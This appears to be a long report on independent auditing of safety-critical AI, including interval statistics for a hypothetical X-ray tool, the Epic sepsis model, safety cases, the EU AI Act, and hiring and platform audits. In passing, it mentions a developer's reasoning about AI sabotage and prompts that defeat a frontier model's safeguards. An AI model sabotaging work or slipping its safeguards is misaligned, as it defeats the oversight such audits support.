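Falco and colleagues model their logging proposals on the aircraft flight recorder. They want recorders in medical devices to store every keypress with its time, and sensor data on the device's state. They also want developers to share anonymised records of near misses, as airlines do to some extent. But they point out that investigators of accidents involving social robots and similar AI systems have no standard specification for such a recorder and no agreed procedure for using one.

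Security differs from the other properties because an attacker looks for the system's weakest point. If outside testers fail to break in, the auditors learn only that those testers could not do it in the time they had.

To fail safely, a system has to handle faults such as a broken server. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues argue that it should also detect when circumstances have changed so much that its training data are no longer a reliable guide. For the hypothetical X-ray tool, such a change could be a new lung disease that filled the wards.

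### Does a result of 93% show that the tool reaches 90%?

Suppose the auditors run the invented tool on 200 images that show a collapsed lung, and it flags 186 of them, or 93%. The maker considers this a pass because the requirement is 90%.

But the 95% Wilson interval, the type the auditors also used for unsuitable inputs, runs from 88.6% to 95.8%. A tool with a true detection rate of 89% could plausibly have produced this result, so the test does not show whether the tool meets its requirement.

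A one-sided 95% limit would be less strict, but here it would give 89.4%, which is still too low. The maker might argue for using it on the grounds that only the lower limit matters, and that is a reasonable choice if the audit plan states it in advance.

With twice as many images and the same detection rate, the tool would flag 372 of 400. The interval would run from 90.1% to 95.1%, and the tool would barely pass, since one more miss would put the lower limit below 90%. A tool whose true rate is 93% would therefore pass a test of this size only a little more than half the time, which gives an honest maker reason to pay for a larger test.

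The overall result can also hide a failure. Suppose 40 of the 400 images came from bedside scanners:

| Scanner | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 341 of 360 | 94.7% | 91.9% to 96.6% |
| Bedside | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 62% to 88% |
| Both | 372 of 400 | 93.0% | 90.1% to 95.1% |

Even with so few bedside images, their whole interval lies below 90%, so the tool fails on these images. The estimate is also below the 85% limit the committee set at its first meeting, and the chair must suspend the tool's use on bedside images.

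The audit plan should name the groups that auditors will check. If auditors instead search through 20 groups after the test, there is a roughly 40% chance that at least one will appear to fail, even if the tool truly detects 90% of cases in every group.

The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. If 100 of every 10,000 images show a collapsed lung, a tool that flags 93% of those and 5% of the rest will produce 93 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about one flag in six will be correct. Radiologists might accept this for a condition that can kill within hours, but the maker should tell them to expect that many false alarms.

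### The Epic sepsis model

A developer's figures can differ widely from a customer's, as they did for a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold the model as part of its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis based on criteria from US health agencies instead of Epic's own, and 2,552 of the stays (7%) met it.

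The researchers first measured how well the score separated patients with sepsis from the others. The usual measure is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

They then looked at what would happen if the software alerted staff at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended:

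- The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- It would have caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (33%) and missed the other 1,709.
- Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even with a single alert per patient.
- It identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

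The last figure is the best guide to the model's usefulness, because an alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating adds little.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair as it applies to the choice of threshold, but tuning the threshold cannot change the area under the curve, which is calculated across all thresholds.

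The different definitions of sepsis probably explain part of the gap. Epic's definition relied partly on billing codes. The model's inputs also included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and a model with that input can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later found that the model did about as well as chance when judged only on scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture.

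In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, so the Michigan figures describe a version the company has replaced. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The same year, the FDA issued guidance that treated sepsis-detection software as a medical device.

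They also came from one health system. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model in nine hospitals of another network and found that its performance varied and was worse where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. A hospital could not have relied on either the Michigan result or Epic's.

### When to rerun a test

Auditors cannot repeat every test a developer has run. They should rerun a test if their opinion depends on it and the developer's conditions differed from those of real use, as they did at Michigan. They should also rerun it if the system has changed since, if the developer dropped data without a good explanation, or if it takes little effort to repeat. For the invented X-ray tool, they would rerun the detection-rate test on each type of scanner and the test with the server disconnected.

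The auditee's records are often sufficient for tests that are expensive or take months, such as a year of continuous operation, provided that the raw data survive and someone outside the development team witnessed the work. Auditors can also watch the auditee's staff run a test, or recalculate the result from the raw data. Recalculation would catch an arithmetic error or a missing group of patients, but it cannot reveal that somebody chose easy images for the test.

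Auditors can also rerun a random sample, as the engineering colleges did with the pollution readings in Gujarat. If a share *f* of a large set of records is wrong, the chance that a sample of *k* contains at least one wrong record is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A sample of 20 gives an 88% chance of finding a problem that affects a tenth of the records, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in a hundred. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread misreporting, but not against a single false entry. Whatever the sample shows, auditors should rerun the few results where an error could conceal a fatal fault.

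### How many trials a rare failure needs

Some failures are too rare for auditors to measure by testing. The calculation behind the rule of three also shows how many trials testers would need to put a limit on such a failure. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is no higher than *r*, they need *n* independent successes in a row, where:

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms, with ln(1 − *r*) close to −*r* for small rates, gives:

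*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

For 95% confidence the numerator is about 3.0.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was no deadlier, a developer would need 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. After one death, the total needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

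Injuries are much more common than deaths, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to support the same claim about injuries. Testing can therefore provide enough evidence about frequent harms long before it can about the most severe ones.

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but developers change their software every few weeks, and Falco and colleagues hold that every change requires new tests. Miles driven with the old version are still useful evidence only to the extent that the developer can show the change did not affect safety.

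The hypothetical X-ray tool has a similar problem. If its maker requires that it attach a flag to the wrong patient no more than once in 100,000 images, the auditors would need about 300,000 images with no such error to check this. At 50,000 images a year, the four hospitals would take six years to supply them.

Even many trials may not help with deliberate misuse of a frontier model, because the formula works only if the trials resemble real use, and attackers look for methods the testers did not try. A model could withstand 300,000 attempts by one method and fail on the first attempt by another.

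### How a safety case combines evidence

When testing alone cannot show that a failure is rare enough, the developer can combine test results with evidence about the design, the procedures around the system and its record in use. A safety case, like the one for the Nimrod aircraft, sets out how this evidence supports the claim that the system is safe.

For the wrong-patient error, the maker of the invented tool might argue as follows:

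1. The matching software picks the wrong patient no more than once in 1,000 images. A test on 3,000 images found no error.
2. A second check compares the patient's name and date of birth with the hospital's records, and misses no more than one wrong match in 100. In a test with 300 deliberate mismatches, it caught them all.
3. A wrong flag therefore gets through no more than once in 1,000 × 100, or 100,000, images.

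The maker has reached its target with 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. Each of the first two steps holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

Step 3 is the weak point, because multiplying the two rates is valid only if the second check works equally well on the errors the first one misses. If a technician selects the wrong patient at the scanner, the name, number and date of birth in the file will all belong to that patient, so both checks will pass the image. The auditors should spend most of their time on this assumption, since repeating the two tests would not reveal the fault.

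Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, a standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, in 2020. The standard requires a safety case but sets no number of test miles or pass mark. Developers must state their claims, connect each one to evidence, and work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, explaining any item they leave out. They must also choose indicators that would show if a claim was wrong, and monitor them after release. For the X-ray example, one indicator could be the number of flags that radiologists report as belonging to somebody else. An independent assessor checks whether the case meets the standard.

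This flexibility suits new technology, for which nobody yet knows the right tests. It also means two developers can comply with UL 4600 after very different amounts of testing.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. The Nimrod team's belief in its aircraft fits this description of confirmation bias. Leveson also complained that hardly anyone had carefully evaluated whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

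One reply, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) suggest in *Eliminative Induction*, is to list the reasons to doubt each claim and then look for evidence that removes them. Confidence depends on how many doubts remain, so a long list of successful tests adds little confidence if none of them addresses the main doubt. Leveson herself wanted engineers to concentrate on showing how a system could be unsafe.

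Defenders can also point out that a checklist does not remove the bias, since an engineer who believes in a product can tick boxes as readily as write arguments. A written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. METR's reviewers, for example, could question Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage because the company had written it down.

These replies help only if someone whose interests differ from the developer's looks for the doubts, because a developer's own list will probably omit whatever the developer has overlooked. The auditing committee could therefore pay a second group to write the strongest case against release, then require the developer to answer it.

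### More independent assessors for greater hazards

Engineers who build industrial and automotive safety systems have long had rules about who may assess their work. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides them into four safety integrity levels. Systems that guard against greater risks need a higher level, and so a lower probability of failing when someone needs them. The assessor must also be more independent:

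| Level | Permitted failures when called on | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | A person who did not work on the system |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | The same, or a separate department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the design is new or complex |
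| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | A separate organisation |

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has four levels from A to D. Engineers choose one according to how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still control the car. The standard does not require a functional safety assessment at level A and only recommends one at level B. At level C the assessor must come from a different team, and at level D from a different department or organisation.

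This principle makes sense, because an assessor's mistake can do more harm when the hazard is greater. It also saves scarce specialists for the systems that need them. But an assessment can satisfy either standard without being a third-party audit. ISO 26262 accepts assessors from another department even at level D, and under IEC 61508 a large company can use one of its own divisions as the "separate organisation" if that division has separate management and resources. Boeing's unit for checking aircraft on the government's behalf shows how assessors can come under pressure when they work for the company whose products they assess.

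IEC 61508 does not govern medical devices, but its safety levels are a useful comparison for the invented X-ray tool's requirement. A tool that may miss one collapsed lung in ten falls just short of level 1, the lowest level. Hospitals should treat it as an aid that speeds up most urgent cases, and protect the patients it misses in some other way, such as a maximum waiting time for every image.

### What the EU AI Act requires

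The EU's AI Act legally requires many of these properties in systems it classes as high-risk. The providers of these systems, usually their makers, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act sets no minimum score for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a system must achieve "an appropriate level" of all three throughout its life, and resist attacks such as the poisoning of its training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in those for general-purpose models, which fall under a separate chapter. However, providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions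 for use, so an assessor can hold the maker of the X-ray tool to its 90%, even though the Act doesn't require that figure.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, either by assessing the system itself or by going to a notified body. The route depends on the kind of system:

| System | Route | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance | Self-assessment if the provider has fully applied official EU standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
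| Other listed uses, including critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement | Self-assessment | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and certain other products that need outside assessment under their own laws | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | August 2, 2028 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Separate laws for each sector, which are to incorporate similar requirements | August 2, 2028 for machinery; no common date for the rest |

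The first two routes come from the European Commission's *Article 43*. The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin that August, but the regulation postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require any provider to do either kind of assessment. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension if the standards are late again.

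Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks that a provider makes in a self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products) complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation against the requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider does not have to show any of this to anyone outside the company before the system goes on sale.

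A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and documentation, and continues to check the quality management system after approval. It can have full access to the training and test data when it needs them. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out suitable tests of its own. It can also get access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. This resembles the approach to rerunning tests described above, except that auditors who suspect a hidden fault might want to examine the model sooner.

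### Gaps in the two routes

Which route a system takes does not depend closely on the danger it poses to life. A provider of AI that helps to run an electricity grid or water supply assesses its own system, although a failure could kill many people. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) cite the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who argues that self-assessment and later monitoring do not provide enough oversight. Hartmann and colleagues want researchers and civil society groups to have access to the models and data, which the Act does not give them.

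Self-assessment has practical advantages. Notified bodies have limited capacity, and sending them every recruitment tool could delay the assessment of more dangerous products. The Commission can also require notified-body assessment for self-assessed uses later, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and how much capacity the notified bodies have. A stronger rule would start with the uses in which an error can kill, as the functional-safety standards do.

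For products such as medical devices, the original Act had a different weakness. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped the procedures in each product law and found that under some of them, assessors never examine the maker's quality management system. They argue that a one-time inspection is a poor way to assess a model that may change or behave unpredictably, so assessors also need to know how the company deals with problems. The Commission's proposed amendment added this check but removed the check on technical documentation. Under some product laws, an assessor could then have approved the company's procedures without testing the AI system.

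The final regulation avoids both problems by requiring an assessment of the quality management system and keeping the provisions on documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which has an institutional interest in outside assessment, but legislators followed their recommendation on this point.

Another gap they found remains for custom-made medical devices. A product in this group counts as high-risk only if the EU law covering it requires an outside assessment, and most custom-made devices are exempt from one. Software made to order for a single patient could therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements even if an error could be fatal.

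The hypothetical X-ray tool is an ordinary product that hospitals use to make diagnostic decisions, so EU medical device law would almost certainly already require a notified body to assess it. From August 2028, that assessment would also cover the AI Act's requirements, although the Commission may exempt some devices from requirements that medical device law already matches. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves convenience or efficiency. But the maker could not avoid the Act by claiming that the tool only sorts a list, because the tool is itself a regulated product.

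However, if the maker lawfully sells one unit before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy the tool new in 2031 even though no one had assessed it under the AI Act, and would have to ask for an audit in its contract if it wanted one.

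## Reporting the result and keeping it current

After testing, the audit team has to turn a list of failures into an opinion that a hospital or regulator can act on. Many readers will see only that opinion, which may be out of date within a week if the maker changes the system.

### Grading the findings

Auditors usually grade a finding by how much harm it could cause, how likely the harm is, and whether another safeguard would prevent it. The labels differ between industries. The auditors of the invented X-ray tool might use four grades, shown here with results from their tests:

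| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Patients could die, and no other safeguard reliably protects them | The tool flags only 77.5% of collapsed lungs on bedside images |
| Major | An important safeguard does not work, but harm would require a second failure | The input check stops only 12 of 45 unsuitable images |
| Minor | A lapse that does not weaken the auditors' conclusion | The logs of 3 past cases out of 20 lack the software version |
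| Observation | Nothing breaches a requirement yet | The warning about a stopped server takes 40 seconds, and the limit is one minute |

Auditors should not base a finding's grade on how much effort the repair takes. The maker could close the former employee's account in a minute, but until it does, that person can change the threshold. Several minor findings can also amount to a major one. If the auditors find several small lapses in how the maker records changes, they may conclude that it does not control changes at all.

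### From findings to an opinion

Financial auditors follow a rule for this step, International Standard on Auditing 705. They first ask whether a problem is material, meaning serious enough to affect a reader's decision. If it is, they ask whether it is pervasive or confined to one part of the accounts. The same questions work for an AI system:

| | Confined to one part | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
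| The auditors found a material failure | Qualified opinion ("except for ...") | Adverse opinion |
| The auditors could not get the evidence they needed | Qualified opinion | No opinion (a "disclaimer") |

If the auditors have enough evidence and find no material failure, they give a clean opinion, even if a few minor findings remain open.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls for the published report to show whether the system met each criterion, as well as the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The results for each criterion help readers whose concerns differ from the auditor's. But counting the criteria met would mislead them, because the X-ray tool could meet 19 out of 20 and fail the one on which patients' lives depend.

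A company that expects an adverse opinion may try to get a disclaimer instead by withholding its logs. The auditors should therefore state who caused the gap in the evidence. If the company caused it without good reason, the committee can treat the disclaimer as an adverse opinion until the auditors see the logs.

### Correcting the draft

The auditee normally sees a draft before the auditors sign it. Lam and colleagues would let the auditee point out only factual errors and omissions that may have materially affected the report. Brundage and colleagues would also let it respond to preliminary conclusions, and would keep its objections and the auditors' answers in the audit record.

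Suppose the maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool sends three comments:

- The draft gives the wrong release date for version 3.2. The auditors check the release record and correct the date.
- The maker asks them to replace "did not meet the requirement" with "is making progress towards the requirement". They refuse, because this would change a conclusion.
- The maker argues that most of the nine collapsed lungs missed on bedside images were too small to need urgent treatment. The auditors print this argument with their reply, which is that the requirement makes no exception for small ones.

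The third comment might be correct. If so, the maker should ask the committee to change the requirement for future audits, after radiologists have agreed on what counts as small.

### Who receives what

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This statement is useful because a company can mislead readers without writing anything false, for instance by quoting the 93% overall detection rate and leaving out the bedside result.

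For the invented tool, the committee and the device regulator would receive everything. The four hospitals need nearly everything, because their staff have to work around the faults. The Illinois law, however, entitles state officials only to a redacted copy.

The auditors should report a critical finding to the committee the day they confirm it. If they waited for the final report, hospitals might keep using the tool on bedside images for another two months.

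### The opinion on the X-ray tool

Suppose the maker repairs the smaller faults and the auditors confirm the repairs before signing. Two findings remain: the failure on bedside images and the weak input check.

The maker would like a single qualified opinion, pointing out that the tool flagged 93% of collapsed lungs overall and that only 10% of those in the test were on bedside images. But bedside scanners produce 41% of the images the tool receives in use. If collapsed lungs are spread between scanners in the same way, the tool's detection rate at the hospitals is

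0.59 × 94.7% + 0.41 × 77.5% ≈ 88%,

which is below the required 90%. A problem that affects two-fifths of the images is also hard to describe as an exception. The auditors therefore give separate opinions for the two types of scanner:

> The auditors give a qualified opinion for fixed scanners and an adverse opinion for bedside scanners. In the auditors' opinion, version 3.2 of the tool, with the threshold in use on March 1, met its technical requirements on frontal X-rays of adults taken on fixed scanners at the four named hospitals, except for the weakness in the input check. It flagged 341 of 360 collapsed lungs on these images (94.7%; 95% interval 91.9% to 96.6%). On bedside images, it flagged 31 of 40 (77.5%; 95% interval 62% to 88%), which did not meet the requirement of at least 90%. Hospitals should not use it on bedside images until the auditors have closed this finding. A random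 sample of 1,500 images included 45 unsuitable ones, of which the tool stopped 12 and scored 33 as if they were valid. The accuracy of its scores on images of children or on side views is unknown. Both opinions expire on August 31 next year, or earlier if one of the changes listed in the report occurs, and they do not cover other hospitals, versions or scanner models. The lead auditor signed this statement on September 1.

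The report would then set out what must happen to each finding:

| | Bedside scanners (critical) | Input check (major) |
|---|---|---|
| Until the repair | The tool stays off for these images, and a radiologist reads each one within an hour | Staff send every image with a blank age or view to a radiologist |
| Repair | A new version by February 28 | Reject blank labels by September 30; recognise the view from the image itself by November 30 |
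| Evidence needed to close it | The new version flags at least 189 of 200 collapsed lungs on bedside images of new patients, and at most 5% of other images | The check stops at least 90 of 100 unsuitable images from new logs, and rejects at most 2% of valid ones |
| If the maker misses the date | The adverse opinion stands | The committee decides whether to suspend all use |

The figure of 189 comes from the Wilson interval, whose lower limit is 90.4% with 189 of 200 and 89.8% with 188. The auditors should also repeat the fixed-scanner test, because training the model on more bedside images might make it worse on images from fixed scanners.

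For the input check, the auditors need new images because the maker has already seen the original 45. If 3% of images are unsuitable, they would have to look through about 3,300 to find 100 unsuitable ones. A letter from the maker saying it has installed the repair would not close either finding.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

Most experience with compulsory algorithm audits comes from hiring software and online platforms. Neither is safety-critical in the sense used here, and checking whether software ranks job applicants with bias requires different tests than checking whether it misses a collapsed lung. But these audits have produced enough published reports for researchers to study what auditors do when a law requires them to give an opinion.

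New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. An independent auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each sex and race group, then divides it by the share in the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, and employers need not act on the result, as The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out.

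For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The researchers could not say how many of the others were in violation, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, and employers judge this for themselves. Two companies could therefore use the same software but only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law, which the researchers call "null compliance".

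Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked at the quality of the audits that employers did publish. They spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Some of the test data were useless for evaluating the tool. For example, one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.

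Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between

*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

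In the example above, suppose the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all of them were women, the tool could have selected between 40 and 90 of 150 women, so the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, and when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

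Some auditors nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One said tools had "passed" even though it lacked data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed anyone.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports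 that the department has since gained staff, money and a more aggressive commissioner, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. For each legal duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. *From regulation to reality*, an article in the audit firm KPMG's magazine Compact, reports that 18 of the 19 companies in the first round, published in late 2024, received a negative overall opinion, with Wikipedia the only exception. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 platforms received negative opinions in the second round, while Stripchat received a positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments.

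These results look much worse than the conclusions on individual duties. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that only 11% of those conclusions were negative in the first round and 6% in the second, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed one duty gets the same label as one that failed dozens. Financial auditors would divide these negative opinions into qualified and adverse ones. The improvement between rounds may mean that platforms complied better, or that they learned what their auditors would accept. KPMG audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

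The auditors said less about the most serious matters. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) examined first-round conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. Only X received any negative conclusions. Auditors consistently gave positive conclusions on the duty to keep documents, which is easy to check. They issued disclaimers, which give no opinion, for four companies that the European Commission was already investigating over systemic risks.

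Critics also object to who sets the benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks used to audit them. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had warned about this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* before the first reports appeared. Under the EU's auditing rules, the platform proposes the benchmark, and an auditor who has suggestions about it can give a conclusion of "positive with comments". If the maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool could set its own benchmark at 75%, the tool's bedside result of 77.5% would pass, possibly with an auditor's comment that the benchmark seemed low.

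Terzis and colleagues also doubted that large accounting firms would give negative opinions to companies whose accounts they might want to audit. The overall opinions do not support this, but negative conclusions on systemic risk are rare, which is consistent with it. Some auditors have contradicted their clients. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

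The second rating also shows that the first had not changed the company's policy. When an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, with dates where applicable, and the company must publish a response giving its reasons for declining any recommendation. Google has published one such response for its search engine and four other services. The rule is useful, but a company can comply with it without fixing the problem.

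The failures in New York and the EU had different causes:

| Weakness | Where it lay |
|---|---|
| New York employers decide whether the law covers their tool | The law |
| They need not act on a bad result | The law |
| They can overwrite last year's audit, and the law provides for no public archive | The law |
| An auditor tested a tool with random scores | The auditing, though the law left the choice of test data too open |
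| An auditor declared a pass with most of the data missing | The auditing |
| The city overlooked faults in published audits | Enforcement |
| EU platforms propose their own benchmarks | The law |
| EU auditors gave no opinion on companies under investigation | Both, since the Act lets auditors decline if they explain why |

Better auditors could not have fixed the faults in the laws. In a hospital, the most dangerous fault would be that the maker is free to ignore a bad result. It could publish the 77.5% result and keep selling the tool for bedside use.

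### Should the full report be public?

Lam and colleagues argue that audit results must be public, at least in a restricted form, because a company has little incentive to change if neither the public nor a regulator can respond to the findings. If the methods are also secret, nobody can judge whether the audit was good. Several of them work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so the disclosure they argue for would also increase scrutiny of their own business.

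Companies reply that a full report can help attackers and competitors. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but a much weaker reason to withhold a whole document. A report on the invented X-ray tool should not have described the former employee's account while the account still worked, and a report on a frontier model should not include the prompts that defeated its safeguards. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission for refusing even to assess whether it could release X's 2023 report on its own risks. The Commission had relied on a general presumption against disclosure. According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*, she said the Commission could withhold only information that might reasonably be regarded as sensitive.

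A harder objection is that publishing audit results can make people less candid. Employees may tell an auditor less if they expect their words to be made public. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors may fear a lawsuit if an honest finding damages a company's sales or share price. Publication can also discourage companies from looking for their own faults. *Null Compliance* notes that a New York employer who publishes a poor impact ratio may invite a discrimination claim, which could cost far more than the fine for having no audit. That risk may have grown since December 2025, when the state expressly allowed claims based on a practice's effect without proof of intent.

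The EU's experience shows that auditors will sign negative opinions even when the opinions are public. However, readers can't tell from the public reports what was left out. Google (2025), for example, published its auditor's report on the Google Play app store as a "Non-Confidential Version".

For a medical tool, publishing nearly everything seems best. A doctor at a fifth hospital might save a patient by knowing that the X-ray tool works badly on bedside images, and no attacker benefits from that knowledge. The maker can keep the model's weights and source code secret, and the auditors can add security findings to the public version once the maker has fixed the flaws. Frontier developers have more to protect, so more of the evidence may have to stay with the committee, regulators and a second audit team.

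### How long an opinion holds

An audit opinion applies to a particular version of a system under particular conditions. Brundage and colleagues want each opinion to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. They would set the timing of reviews by how fast each subject changes: yearly or half-yearly for management and safety culture, after each event for releases and serious incidents, and continuously for settings and user behaviour.

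For the hypothetical X-ray tool, the list might be:

| Change | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|
| New model version or threshold | Does not cover the new version until the auditors have tested it |
| New make of scanner | Does not cover its images |
| Use at a fifth hospital | Does not cover that hospital until the auditors have sampled its images |
| Death after a missed case | Stands while the auditors investigate, unless they find a fault they had not known about |
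| Repair of a spelling mistake on the screen | None |
| Twelve months pass | Expires |

The last two rows are there for practical reasons. If every small repair reopened the audit, the maker would delay repairs, including security updates. The expiry date catches gradual changes that nobody reported. Brundage and colleagues concede that experts have not agreed on how large a change in a frontier model should trigger a new review.

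Automatic monitoring can cover the time between reviews, but it may miss the failure that matters most. Suppose the hospitals send 50,000 images a year, or about 960 a week, and one in 100 shows a collapsed lung. If the tool flags 93% of those and 5% of the rest, it will raise about 57 flags a week. The weekly count would usually stay within three standard deviations of that, between 35 and 78, so the software could alert the maker whenever the count falls outside that range.

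Suppose a faulty update makes the tool miss every collapsed lung but leaves its false alarms unchanged. The weekly count of flags falls by only nine, to about 48, and no alert appears. The hospitals should therefore also check whether the tool flagged each collapsed lung that their doctors confirm, about 40 a month. This is slower than counting flags, but it would reveal the fault within days.

### Changes approved in advance

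Retesting every version is expensive, and a maker that has to wait months for approval may leave a known fault in place. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The maker can then release the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

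1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

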